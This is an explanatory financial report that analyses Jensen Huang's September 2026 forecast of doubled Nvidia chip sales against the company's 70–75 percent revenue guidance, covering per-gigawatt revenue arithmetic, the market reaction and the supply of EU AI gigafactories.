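# Jensen Huang's September 2026 forecast that Nvidia will sell twice as many chips in 2027

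## What Huang said and what Nvidia had already forecast

On 17 September 2026 Jensen Huang, founder and then chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told reporters in Scotland that he expected the company to sell twice as many chips in the coming year. Nvidia is the largest seller of the processors that run most artificial intelligence, so a forecast of its sales is also roughly a forecast of how fast the world will add computing power for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year*, compared Huang's remark with the lower forecast Nvidia had given investors three weeks earlier, which was for about 70 percent more revenue over much the same period.

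The fullest account of the remark is *英伟达CEO黄仁勋：明年公司芯片销量将翻倍* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Huang based the forecast on the value that AI is adding across industries and economies, and said that people want to invest in it in almost every country where Nvidia does business. He added that Nvidia was limited not by demand but by its ability to get chips made, which it leaves to outside manufacturers. If production is the limit, strong demand only lengthens the queue of orders, and Nvidia must get about twice as many chips made to sell twice as many.

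Huang gave no number of chips, and Nvidia does not publish one. The closest figure to a public baseline covers only its Blackwell generation. According to 财联社, Huang said in the autumn of 2025 that Nvidia had delivered six million Blackwell processors within four quarters.

Huang was speaking at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, where King Charles III had gathered senior people from the AI industry to discuss safety. The guests included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief. The king urged them to make sure AI remains under control (Chan, 2026, *The king and AI*). Huang argued for keeping unsafe products off the market while engineers improve them, saying "If it's not ready, just hold it back" (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*). He did not support a pause in AI development.

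### What Nvidia sells and who buys it

Nvidia's main product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which takes a very large number of simple calculations at once, and AI models need much the same kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's two current generations of data-center systems are Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, whose production shipments began in August 2026.

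"Chips" covers more than GPUs. Nvidia also sells general-purpose processors (CPUs), switch and optical chips that carry data between machines, laptop chips, the Jetson line for robots and cars, and the chip inside Nintendo's Switch 2 games console. Huang did not say which of these his forecast includes. In data centers, customers mostly buy whole systems. A Vera Rubin installation combines GPUs with CPUs and several kinds of networking equipment, and Huang expects most of the world's data centers to use a version that links 72 GPUs in one cabinet.

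Nearly all of Nvidia's revenue comes from those data centers. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, including $89.0 billion from data centers. The other $7.2 billion came from what the company calls edge computing, which covers products for PCs, workstations, robots and vehicles.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, divided data-center revenue by type of customer on a call with analysts on 26 August (NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, accounted for $49 billion. All other customers accounted for $40 billion, and revenue from them grew faster, by 25 percent in the quarter compared with 13 percent for hyperscalers. Neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI computing, are prominent in this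 second group. The group also includes businesses that run their own machines and governments that want AI computing within their borders, though Kress said that governments mostly buy through regional neoclouds.

The two groups are less distinct than they appear in the figures. Hyperscalers rent capacity from neoclouds when their own data centers cannot keep up with demand, so a GPU that Nvidia sells to a neocloud may serve a hyperscaler's customers. Developers of the leading AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use a great deal of Nvidia's hardware but often rent it from cloud companies, which place the orders with Nvidia.

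For the hyperscalers, these purchases are capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and their equipment. Kress expected the five largest to spend nearly $800 billion in capital spending in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. That money also pays for land, buildings, power supply and other companies' chips, so only part of it goes to Nvidia. The industry tends to measure neoclouds by how much electrical power their data centers can draw. Kress expected Nvidia's neocloud partners to finish 2026 with eight gigawatts, up from about three a year earlier. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

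### The fiscal year, and what counts as guidance

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and takes its number from the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 closed on 25 January 2026, and fiscal 2028 runs from late January 2027 to late January 2028. That is almost the same twelve months as calendar 2027, so it makes little difference which one Huang meant when he spoke of next year.

It matters that he was talking to reporters, because companies listed on a stock exchange commonly issue formal forecasts of their results, called guidance, to all investors at once. Nvidia issues guidance every quarter, in a written release and then on a call with analysts. Each forecast covers a stated period and a measure that the company will later report, usually with a margin of error, so anyone can compare it with the result three months later. Guidance is still not a promise. Toshiya Hari, who handles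 Nvidia's investor relations, opened the August call with the customary warning that actual results might differ materially, and added that the company had no duty to update its statements unless the law required it.

Huang gave no margin of error in Scotland and didn't define how he was measuring chip sales. Nvidia's later reports won't directly confirm or refute his forecast, because the company reports sales in dollars, not chips. The forecast is still worth considering, since few people were in a better position to know how many chips Nvidia had asked its suppliers to make. But it is a weaker commitment than the August figures, which Nvidia gave to its shareholders.

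Some of those figures were also firmer than others. The outlook in NVIDIA's written release covers only the next quarter. Kress gave the growth figure for fiscal 2028 on the call and described it as a "preliminary expectation".

### The forecast of 26 August

In the results Nvidia published that day, revenue was 106 percent higher than a year before, and net income was $59.7 billion.

| Period | Ends | Revenue | Status on 26 August 2026 |
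|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, fiscal 2026 | July 2025 | $46.7 billion | Reported |
| First quarter, fiscal 2027 | April 2026 | $81.6 billion | Reported |
| Second quarter, fiscal 2027 | July 2026 | $96.2 billion | Reported |
| Third quarter, fiscal 2027 | October 2026 | $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2 percent | Written guidance |
| Fiscal 2028 | January 2028 | About 70 percent above fiscal 2027 | Preliminary, given on the call |

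Kress announced the 70 percent near the start of her remarks and immediately added, "This is a supply-constrained outlook." She meant that it reflected how much Nvidia's suppliers could make, not how much customers wanted to buy. A few minutes later she said of demand, "Customers' forecasts point to our growth doubling next year." She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. The outlook also left out sales of AI processors to data centers in China, for which Nvidia needed US government licenses.

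Kress's sentence about customers could mean that Nvidia's growth rate would double or that its revenue would. Revenue was already growing by about 100 percent a year, so doubling the growth rate would triple revenue in a year. On the call, Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research and James Schneider of Goldman Sachs each spoke of demand growing by 100 percent, and neither Kress nor Huang corrected them. The sensible reading is that customers' combined plans implied a doubling of Nvidia's revenue. Those plans were forecasts, which are less firm than signed orders, and Nvidia did not publish them.

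Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked what the growth figure would be if supply were no obstacle. Huang did not give a number, but said, "The unconstrained would be a lot higher." When Schneider asked him to rank the shortages by severity, he declined and said that the entire supply chain was under strain. Of the supply Nvidia had already secured, he said, "we have more supply than 70%, but about 70%." He added that new capacity would come online through the year and that Nvidia would press its suppliers for more. As of August, then, Huang was presenting 70 percent as something Nvidia could already deliver, with some room above it. Kress similarly based her confidence on Nvidia's supply commitments, the sums it has promised to suppliers for future parts and production capacity.

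"We've never forecasted or never guided to a year in advance," Huang said when Moore asked why Nvidia was now willing to. He explained that customers building data centers now have to secure land, electrical power and a building before they can install equipment, often two or three years ahead. Nvidia now takes part in those arrangements, so it knows earlier where its systems will go. It also places orders with its own suppliers far in advance. Huang wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to work from the same figure, because they were all committing large resources based on what they expected Nvidia to sell.

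Nvidia gave its fiscal 2028 forecast only as a percentage, when fiscal 2027 was just half over. Revenue for the first six months of fiscal 2027 was $177.8 billion. If third-quarter revenue is $108 billion, as expected, and the fourth quarter only matches it, the year's total will be about $394 billion. Growth of 70 percent would then bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $670 billion. 财联社 put the implied figure at about $673 billion, and by mid-September analysts' average estimate was roughly $678 billion, according to Duprey (2026), in *Nvidia Expects Chip Sales to Double in 2027*. Every extra $10 billion of sales in fiscal 2027 would add $17 billion to the fiscal 2028 figure implied by 70 percent growth.

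If revenue doubled from $394 billion, as customers' forecasts suggested, it would reach about $788 billion, nearly $120 billion more than Nvidia's forecast implied. Nvidia expected to lose or postpone that much revenue in a single year, more than it had ever taken in one quarter, because its suppliers could not make enough.

Growth of 70 percent would be a slowdown for Nvidia, whose revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027 was 96 percent higher than a year before. But Rasgon calculated on the call that the forecast implied something like $200 billion more than the company's previous outlook of $1 trillion of sales over three years.

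Kress expected Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, to fall from 75 percent in the quarter just ended to between 71 and 72 percent by the fourth quarter, because memory had become much more expensive. She expected it to settle at 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028, once price increases that Nvidia had already made took effect.

Earlier in September, at a Goldman Sachs technology conference, Huang repeated that Nvidia was confident of getting enough supply to support rapid growth, as 黃 (2026) reports in *AI教父再釋出驚人展望！黃仁勳喊「明年晶片銷量翻倍」 比70%成長財測更猛？*. His remark at the summit in Scotland went further, though how much further is debatable. On the August call, the doubling was in customers' forecasts, and Kress immediately added that Nvidia expected to fall short of it. Neither she nor Huang forecast a total number of chips. In Scotland, Huang said he expected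 Nvidia's own chip sales to double, while still naming production as the bottleneck. Duprey therefore oversimplifies by treating the remark as an echo of the August call. Constantin is more accurate in treating it as a larger number than the guidance, although chips and revenue are different measures and need not grow at the same rate.

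## Whether twice as many chips fits with 70 percent more revenue

Huang's forecast and the company's guidance of 70 percent revenue growth can both come true, but only if Nvidia's average revenue per chip is 15 percent lower in 2027 than in 2026, because 1.7 divided by 2 is 0.85. Nvidia raised its growth forecast to about 75 percent in November, which reduces the required fall to about 12.5 percent.

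Average revenue per chip can fall without any price cut, just as a carmaker's average revenue per car falls if it sells many more small cars and the same number of luxury models. But for GPUs, Nvidia's plans point to a higher average. The price increases that Kress mentioned in August take effect at the start of fiscal 2028. Customers are also moving from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, which brings Nvidia much more revenue per data center.

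### Revenue per gigawatt

Nvidia does not publish its average revenue per chip. The nearest substitute is the revenue it can earn from each gigawatt of data-center capacity. On the August call, Nvidia put this at about $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for its successor, Blackwell, and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Huang put the total cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $60 billion, so Nvidia hopes to collect about two-thirds of that with Vera Rubin.

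Kress called these sums Nvidia's "revenue opportunity", meaning what a customer would spend if it bought everything Nvidia offers for such a site. The $40 billion covers the Rubin GPU, the Vera CPU, the NVLink connections between GPUs in a cabinet and the InfiniBand or Ethernet network between cabinets. It also covers the Groq LPU, a separate processor that helps trained AI models answer faster. Huang expects the vast majority of data centers to do without the LPU, so the average customer will probably spend less than $40 billion per gigawatt.

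Suppose Nvidia sold only Blackwell systems one year and only Vera Rubin systems the next. In the first year, $100 billion of sales would equip 4 gigawatts. In the second, $170 billion of sales would equip 4.25 gigawatts. Revenue would grow by 70 percent, while computing capacity, measured by power draw, would grow by about 6 percent.

The actual shift from Blackwell to Vera Rubin is more gradual. Vera Rubin contributed nothing in the first half of fiscal 2027, and Kress expected it to supply about 20 percent of data-center revenue in the third quarter. If its share rose to about half in the fourth, it would account for roughly a fifth of data-center revenue for the full year. Kress gave no share for fiscal 2028, so the table below shows results for several. If *s* is Vera Rubin's share of data-center revenue and Blackwell supplies the rest, each $1 billion equips (1 − *s*)/25 + *s*/40 gigawatts.

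| Vera Rubin's share, fiscal 2027 | Vera Rubin's share, fiscal 2028 | Growth in gigawatts if revenue grows 70% | If revenue grows 75% | If revenue doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 42% | 47% | 68% |
| 20% | 80% | 29% | 32% | 51% |
| 20% | 100% | 15% | 18% | 35% |
| 0% | 100% | 6% | 9% | 25% |

A share of 80 percent seems a reasonable middle case for a year when Nvidia expects its fastest product launch ever. At that share, 70 percent more revenue would be enough to equip 29 percent more gigawatts. Doubling the gigawatts equipped would require data-center revenue to grow by 164 percent.

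The result depends on the figure of $40 billion per gigawatt, which is probably too high for an average customer. At $35 billion, the middle case gives 39 percent more gigawatts, and at $30 billion it gives 52 percent more. Even if Vera Rubin earned Nvidia the same amount per gigawatt as Blackwell does, 70 percent more revenue would mean only 70 percent more gigawatts.

Nvidia could still double its GPU sales in the middle case if each gigawatt held 55 percent more GPUs. The only relevant public figure comes from the Portsmouth campus, a 4.25-gigawatt site that SoftBank's energy business is developing and OpenAI will use. Kress said that each generation of Nvidia systems there could represent about 1.5 million GPUs, or about 353,000 per gigawatt. She gave the same figure for every generation, which suggests that Nvidia does not expect newer systems to fit many more GPUs into the same power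 supply. The figure is rounded and covers only one site, but it does not support a 55 percent increase.

Duprey credits the expected doubling of chip sales partly to Vera Rubin's higher revenue per gigawatt. Higher revenue per gigawatt would help Nvidia double its revenue, but it makes a doubling of the number of GPUs sold less likely if revenue grows 70 or 75 percent. The more Nvidia earns from each GPU and the equipment around it, the fewer GPUs it needs to sell to reach a given revenue.

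### How many chips Nvidia sells

Outsiders have no total unit count from Nvidia, and the partial figures they do have don't provide a baseline for 2026. In autumn 2025, Huang gave a figure of six million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters, which covers past deliveries of a single generation. On the August call, Kress announced that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, would deploy an additional 2 million GPUs between the third quarter of fiscal 2027 and the second quarter of fiscal 2029. That is a million a year if spread evenly, but it covers only one customer's future purchases.

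Some of the figures may count dies and others packages. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component mounted on a circuit board. Each Blackwell package contains two GPU dies, so six million Blackwell GPUs could mean six million packages or three million. 财联社 repeats the number without specifying which.

Huang was probably counting dies rather than packages, judging by a rough check against Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia took in $215.9 billion from all its products in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. Huang's four quarters ended before that fiscal year did, and sales were rising throughout, so Blackwell must have brought in less than $216 billion over the period. If he meant six million packages, that is less than $36,000 each, including the networking and other equipment sold with them. The figures from the August call imply about $71,000 per GPU, which is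 $25 billion per gigawatt divided by 353,000 GPUs. If he meant six million dies, or three million packages, the upper limit is $72,000 per package, just above the August figure. This check assumes that the Portsmouth ratio also holds for Blackwell.

The same ratios give rough totals. Data-center revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $390 billion, enough for 14 to 15 gigawatts of equipment if Vera Rubin supplies a fifth of it. At 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt, that is roughly five million packages. Revenue growth of 70 to 75 percent would raise the number of packages to 6.5 to 7 million in the middle case. Doubling the number of packages would mean more than ten million of them and data-center revenue of about $1 trillion. These estimates rest on two round numbers from one conference call, and the true totals could easily be a third higher or lower. The ratio between the two years is more reliable,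 because an error in GPUs per gigawatt affects both years alike.

### Ways to reconcile the two forecasts

Huang may have meant every chip Nvidia makes, not just GPUs. This reading is most plausible if he was thinking of data centers, where CPUs, networking equipment and LPUs add to the chip count without adding GPUs. Kress expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, and Nvidia now sells the Vera CPU separately as well as inside its GPU systems. Sales of its Spectrum-X Ethernet networking equipment were 2.6 times as high in the July quarter as a year earlier. The Groq systems, which fill whole cabinets with LPUs, were just about to start shipping in volume.

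Suppose GPUs make up a quarter of the chips Nvidia sells to data centers and grow by 29 percent. The total would double if the other three-quarters grew by about 124 percent. That is fast but not absurd, because some of those products have almost no sales in 2026. If GPUs are half the total, the rest must grow by 171 percent, which is harder to believe. Nvidia publishes neither the proportions nor the growth rates, so nobody outside the company can confirm this explanation.

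The two figures are harder to reconcile if the chip count includes consumer products. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing, edge computing brought in $8.2 billion in the October quarter, 42 percent more than a year before. A games console chip costs a small fraction of what a data-center GPU does, so these products must make up a much larger share of Nvidia's chips than of its revenue. If their unit sales grow at close to 42 percent, Nvidia's total chip sales will fall well short of doubling.

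Counting dies instead of packages does little to explain the doubling. Rubin and Blackwell GPUs have two large dies each, so counting dies doubles the totals for both years without changing the growth rate. Mistakenly comparing packages in 2026 with dies in 2027 would not explain it either, because in the middle case that would give growth of 157 percent, more than Huang forecast. The number of dies could grow faster than the number of packages if Nvidia started putting more dies in each package. But if Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin, has four, it would have to make up more than half of all packages in fiscal 2028 for the number of dies to double. Kress's outlook for that year was about the growing supply of Vera Rubin and did not mention Rubin Ultra.

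A more natural explanation is that Huang was describing demand, as Kress had done three weeks earlier when she spoke of "growth doubling". The reasons he gave in Scotland were also about demand. But his forecast was for the number of chips Nvidia would sell, and a company limited by production sells fewer than its customers want.

The possible meanings of Kress's phrase differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Nvidia's revenue is on course to grow by about 96 percent in fiscal 2027, from $215.9 billion to about $424 billion. If that growth rate doubled, revenue would reach about $1.24 trillion in fiscal 2028. If revenue itself doubled, it would reach $847 billion. If the yearly increase in dollars doubled, from $208 billion to $415 billion, revenue would reach $839 billion, which is close to double because revenue is already nearly doubling this year. Nvidia's August guidance implied a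 smaller fiscal 2027 total, and doubling the dollar increase would then have meant growth of about 90 percent, still close to the 100 percent that analysts took from the call. Constantin also understood Kress to mean that revenue could double if Nvidia had enough supply.

Doubling revenue would still not double the number of GPUs sold. In the middle case above, it would equip only 51 percent more gigawatts. Even if suppliers could fill every order, Nvidia would probably not sell twice as many GPUs in fiscal 2028 unless its revenue per GPU stayed flat or fell.

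The remaining possibility is that Huang spoke loosely and said "chips" to mean Nvidia's business. He was answering reporters rather than presenting results. Executives and journalists often say "chip sales" without specifying units or dollars, and Betz presented the remark as a projection of financial growth. But 财联社's account refers explicitly to the number of chips, and Huang knows the difference between units and revenue well.

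The most likely explanation is still that Huang was speaking loosely and had the August demand figure in mind. This doesn't require an unpublished chip count or a sudden change in how Nvidia builds its products, and the August call was only three weeks old. The total number of data-center chips sold could also double, which would make the forecast literally true. A doubling of GPUs fits the company's guidance least well, although most people would take that meaning from the headlines.

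If Huang knew in September of enough new supply to double GPU sales, Nvidia's next forecast should have risen sharply, but it rose by only five percentage points.

### What each growth rate means in dollars

How much revenue a growth rate implies depends on the base, which has been changing. Nvidia took in $177.8 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. Third-quarter revenue was $115.8 billion, according to Nvidia's November results, well above the $108 billion it had forecast. For the fourth quarter, it expects $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent. Analysts had expected $125 billion, below the bottom of that range, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). Revenue for the full year would therefore be $423.6 billion, or between about $420 billion and $428 billion given the margin of error on the fourth-quarter forecast.

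| Base for fiscal 2027 | Revenue in fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 at 70% growth | At 75% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' estimate before the August results | $396 billion | $673 billion | $693 billion | $792 billion |
| Base implied by Fortune's August calculation | $406–412 billion | $690–700 billion | $710–721 billion | $812–824 billion |
| Three reported quarters plus the November forecast | $424 billion | $720 billion | $741 billion | $847 billion |

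The first two rows show why the press gave such different dollar values for the same 70 percent growth. Before Nvidia published its August results, analysts expected revenue to grow 44 percent in fiscal 2028 (S&P Global, 2026), to roughly $570 billion (Fortune, 2026). Those figures imply fiscal 2027 revenue of about $396 billion, and 70 percent growth on that gives $673 billion, the amount 财联社 printed. 财联社 or its source seems to have applied Nvidia's new growth rate to the analysts' old estimate of fiscal 2027 revenue.

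Fortune calculated that revenue would be $690 billion to $700 billion in fiscal 2028. With 70 percent growth, that implies $406 billion to $412 billion in fiscal 2027. Subtracting first-half revenue and the third-quarter forecast leaves about $120 billion to $126 billion for the fourth quarter, which was a good guess, if still a little low. The $678 billion that Duprey cites is instead an average of forecasts by analysts, who could disagree with Nvidia about the growth rate as well as fiscal 2027 revenue.

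By November the base had exceeded all of these estimates. Nvidia's latest forecast implies $741 billion, which is $68 billion more than the $673 billion in 财联社's report. About $47 billion of the difference comes from the larger base and only $21 billion from the higher growth rate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that Kress repeated the 75 percent growth forecast at an investor conference on 1 December and pointed out that it now applied to a higher fiscal 2027 total.

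Nvidia's forecast for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 includes an extra week, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), which makes the base for fiscal 2028 growth slightly larger. At the forecast pace, the 14th week adds about $9 billion in revenue. Fiscal 2028 returns to 52 weeks, so 75 percent growth for the year means about 78 percent growth in average weekly revenue.

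The difference between 75 and 100 percent growth on the current base is $106 billion, nearly as much as Nvidia took in during the October quarter. The gap is smaller using the estimates from August, when there was talk of a doubling and analysts expected revenue of $396 billion for fiscal 2027. Twice that is $792 billion, only about $50 billion more than Nvidia now forecasts for fiscal 2028.

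## How shareholders and commentators received the forecast

Nvidia's shares rose on the day of Huang's remark, but by much less than they had after the August forecast. They were up about 2 percent at $219 in late morning on 17 September, according to Duprey, and closed up 2.54 percent, according to 中国基金报's *芯片股暴涨，黄仁勋最新发声* (2026). The gain added roughly $130 billion to the company's market value.

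Gerut (2026) reported in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* that the shares rose more than 4 percent in after-hours trading on 26 August, when Kress announced the forecast of 70 percent sales growth. The gain reached 8.7 percent in the next day's full session. Kumar, in *Nvidia Shares Surge 9% After Forecasting 70% Sales Growth*, put the increase in market value at around $442 billion and called it the strongest daily gain since April 2025.

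| | 27 August | 17 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | +8.7% | +2.5% |
| S&P 500 | +0.7% | +1.1% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.6% | +1.7% |
| Broadcom | +4.5% | +2.3% |
| Intel | +4.4% | +7.7% |
| Nvidia's closing price | $227.98 | About $220 |

Nvidia lifted the market in August. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks climb after strong Nvidia earnings* (2026) reports that technology gained 3.4 percent that day while the other ten sectors of the S&P 500 fell. *엔비디아 호실적에 뉴욕증시 일제히 상승…나스닥 1.57%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Nvidia also rose far more than the Philadelphia semiconductor index of chip companies, which gained 2.33 percent. Investors also had news besides the forecast for fiscal 2028. Nvidia had just reported a better quarter than analysts expected, and the press was reporting that it would buy Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, for $12.9 billion.

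The whole market was recovering on 17 September, the day Huang made the forecast. It had fallen the day before, when the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years. *Stocks Soar as Fed Uncertainty Fades* (Venema, 2026) credits the rebound to easing bond yields and surging technology stocks. *美股全线爆发，芯片巨头，突现多个重磅消息* (证券时报, 2026) lists other good news for chip companies alongside Huang's remark. Nebius announced that it would raise its GPU rental prices by about 20 percent on average, and Intel's chief executive said the company could meet only about half of its leading customers' demand for CPUs. Intel, AMD and Arm all rose more than 6 percent, outpacing Nvidia, which beat the S&P 500 by 1.4 percentage points and the Nasdaq by less than one. Huang's remark probably accounts for at most about one percentage point of Nvidia's rise, and possibly none.

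### Why the remark moved the price less

A share price already reflects the profits investors expect, so news moves it only by changing those expectations. A forecast of worse results can raise the price if investors had expected even worse. In August, Nvidia forecast that its gross margin would slip from 75 to 74 percent in the next quarter. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Gerut that the market had expected 72.6 percent, so the decline was mildly good news to investors.

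The 70 percent figure was a much bigger surprise. Analysts had expected revenue of about $570 billion in fiscal 2028, and Nvidia's forecast implied at least $100 billion more. Otto said the figure "blew away expectations".

How much Huang's remark surprised investors depends on what they thought he meant. If they thought he was repeating that customers wanted twice as much, they had known this for three weeks and had no reason to pay more for the shares. If they thought he meant that revenue would double, he was implying about $788 billion, based on forecasts at the time, or about $110 billion more than analysts expected. That surprise would have been close to the size of August's, and the shares should have jumped by several percent more than the market.

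Judging by the share price, shareholders as a group didn't add a doubling of revenue to their expectations. Their reaction fits the view that Huang was loosely restating the August demand figure. It would also fit if investors believed him about the number of chips but expected less revenue from each, or if they gave little weight to an informal answer to reporters.

### Analysts' estimates and price targets

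Gerut puts the average estimate of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 growth before the August call at 44 percent, and Kumar puts it at 45 percent. 财联社's *美股收盘：英伟达暴涨近9%点燃AI行情* (2026) puts the general expectation at about 40 percent and reports that Morgan Stanley, whose analyst Joseph Moore was more optimistic than most, had forecast 52 percent. All four estimates were well below 70 percent.

By mid-September the average revenue estimate had risen by 19 percent, from about $570 billion to the $678 billion that Duprey cites. That is about 72 percent more than the fiscal 2027 revenue that Nvidia's guidance then implied, which put analysts almost exactly at the company's own forecast. Their estimate of fiscal 2028 earnings per share rose from $12.67 to $15.57 over ninety days. In the last thirty of those days analysts raised their earnings estimates 39 times and never cut them.

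Duprey published these figures within hours of Huang's remark, so they reflect the response to Nvidia's August guidance, not to his new forecast. They are also weak evidence that the guidance of 70 percent is right. Most analysts raised their estimates because Nvidia had told them to expect more, and they know much less than the company does about its orders and supplies.

Analysts also publish price targets, which are estimates of what a share should be worth, usually in a year's time. Duprey put the average target for Nvidia in September at $329. 财联社 cited an average of $324.30 from TipRanks, a site that compiles analysts' ratings, and counted 30 buy recommendations over three months. Both averages were about 50% above the share price.

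Investors were more cautious. At $219 a share, they were paying about 14 times the earnings that analysts expected for fiscal 2028, which is low for a company that expects to grow by 70 percent that year. They must have doubted that Nvidia would earn that much, or that it would keep doing so. The shares were 2 percent lower than a month earlier, before Nvidia gave its forecast, even though analysts had since raised their revenue estimates by almost a fifth. Higher interest rates probably explain some of the fall, because they make future profits worth less today. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was close to 5 percent.

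### Good news for shareholders

Investment writers mostly took the remark as one more reason for optimism. Duprey, of the investing site 24/7 Wall St., wrote that Huang had "confirmed" the doubling and that the comment "lands on top of an already-hot setup". He cited Nvidia's supply commitments, its customers' plans and rising earnings estimates, all of which were public before Huang spoke. The same page advertised the site's list of the ten best stocks to buy, which did not include Nvidia. Articles like this are better evidence of what investors were being told than of Nvidia's production.

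Chinese financial media were also favorable. 中国基金报 saw the remark as further proof of strong demand for AI chips, and 财联社 called it another strong growth forecast from the company. 财联社 noted that Huang's opposition to a pause in AI development suits Nvidia's commercial interests, since wider use of AI increases sales of GPUs and networking equipment. It did not question his sales forecast on those grounds, although the same incentive applies.

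The best-known analyst endorsements were of the August guidance, three weeks before the summit in Scotland. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives, a widely quoted technology analyst, described "a masterpiece quarter with stunning guidance" to Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from…*. He also said the forecast for the next quarter was well ahead of "whisper numbers", the informal expectations that circulate among investors. Gerut, however, puts the whisper range at $105 billion to $108 billion, so Nvidia's $108 billion would only match the top of it. Ives cautioned that the problem of debt and bond yields "is not going away".

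Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* went further than Ives and predicted that the 70 percent "will prove to be conservative". The investment research firm reasoned that the forecast assumed limited supply, so Nvidia could exceed it if suppliers expanded faster than expected. It also noted that Nvidia regularly beats its own guidance and then raises it. Nvidia's increase to about 75 percent in November moved in the direction Morningstar predicted but was still far from a doubling.

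Morningstar raised its estimate of the shares' fair value by 11 percent, from $280 to $310. Nvidia's revenue forecast for fiscal 2028 was more than 20 percent above Morningstar's previous estimate. The smaller change in fair value makes sense, because one very good year accounts for only part of a company's lifetime value. Morningstar thought the shares were cheap because the market was "skeptical about future AI spending". It had believed that investors expected the largest hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027 to be about $1 trillion or less, while Kress put it at $1.3 trillion.

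### Reservations about the forecast

Few established outlets seem to have questioned the remark itself. It was too vague to criticize in much detail, and much of the coverage of the summit was about AI safety. Many commentators may also have thought they had heard the forecast before. The lack of criticism is therefore poor evidence that they found the doubling credible.

There was more doubt about the growth Nvidia had forecast in August, and about AI investment generally. Lale Akoner, a strategist at the trading platform eToro, accepted that demand was not running out, but told reporters that growth on this scale was becoming more expensive and more dependent on capital, according to 财联社's August market report. In a note written before the August results, Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial objected to Nvidia's price increases, which he put at about 15 percent. Gerut quotes him as calling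 them "dangerous" while customers still do not know what return they will earn on AI. He was also uneasy about Nvidia's guarantees for its customers.

The objection to higher prices is relevant to the forecast of doubling chip sales because a customer with a fixed budget buys fewer chips when each one costs more. This hardly matters while supply is short, because another customer will buy whatever the first one gives up, but it would matter a great deal if customers began to doubt their returns.

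On the day it reported Huang's remark, 中国基金报 also wrote that several large institutions were warning of a fall in US shares, and that some had already sold all their AI investments because they thought the expansion had gone too far.

### Who gets scarce chips first

Constantin, writing for the European technology site The Next Web, was the clearest exception to the uncritical coverage. She stressed the gap between Huang's forecast and the guidance, and wrote that doubling shipments "means capacity that does not exist yet". She also asked who would get chips first if Nvidia cannot make enough for everyone.

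Her example was the European Union's plan for up to seven AI gigafactories, large computing centers meant to help European companies and researchers develop advanced AI. Each would have around 100,000 chips, according to the European Commission. The gigafactories will buy these chips on the open market, competing with the hyperscalers for the same production. The total budget is about €30 billion, but only about €1 billion of the public share is committed, roughly what Nvidia's data-center business takes in each day.

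The seven sites would need about 700,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly one million GPUs that Amazon's cloud business alone plans to add each year. This would be a large but not exceptional order for Nvidia.

How hard it would be to supply Europe's entire program depends on which version of the forecast comes true. If the number of GPUs doubled from the rough estimate of five million in fiscal 2027, the program would take about a seventh of the additional five million. If revenue growth of 70 to 75 percent brought only 1.5 to 2 million more GPUs, as in the middle case above, the program would take between a third and a half of them. In that case, either other customers would have to accept much slower growth or Europe would have to wait.

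The projects seem more likely to wait. Large customers now plan their sites with Nvidia two or three years ahead, but the Commission opened its call for tenders only on 30 July 2026. Projects still competing for selection can hardly have made the same preparations as a hyperscaler with a site under construction, so they will probably order after larger customers have claimed much of the 2027 supply.

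The gigafactories may also be short of money. €30 billion spread over 700,000 chips is about €43,000 per chip, which would also have to cover buildings and power supply. The estimate above for Nvidia's equipment alone was about $71,000 per Blackwell GPU, and the same method gives about $113,000 for Vera Rubin. Both estimates are rough, and the Commission's figure may refer to cheaper chips or to dies. But on these numbers, Europe could not afford seven sites of the planned size even if Nvidia gave it priority.

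## The case that customers want twice as many chips

Europe's gigafactories would have to wait behind many other buyers. Nvidia's explanation for the wait is that computing power now pays for itself. A cloud company that installs more GPUs can rent them out immediately, and the AI developers that rent them can serve more paying customers. On Nvidia's August call, Huang told analysts that with more computing the industry "could generate more profitable tokens". Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token. If each additional GPU earns more than it costs, customers should want as many as they can pay for and plug in.

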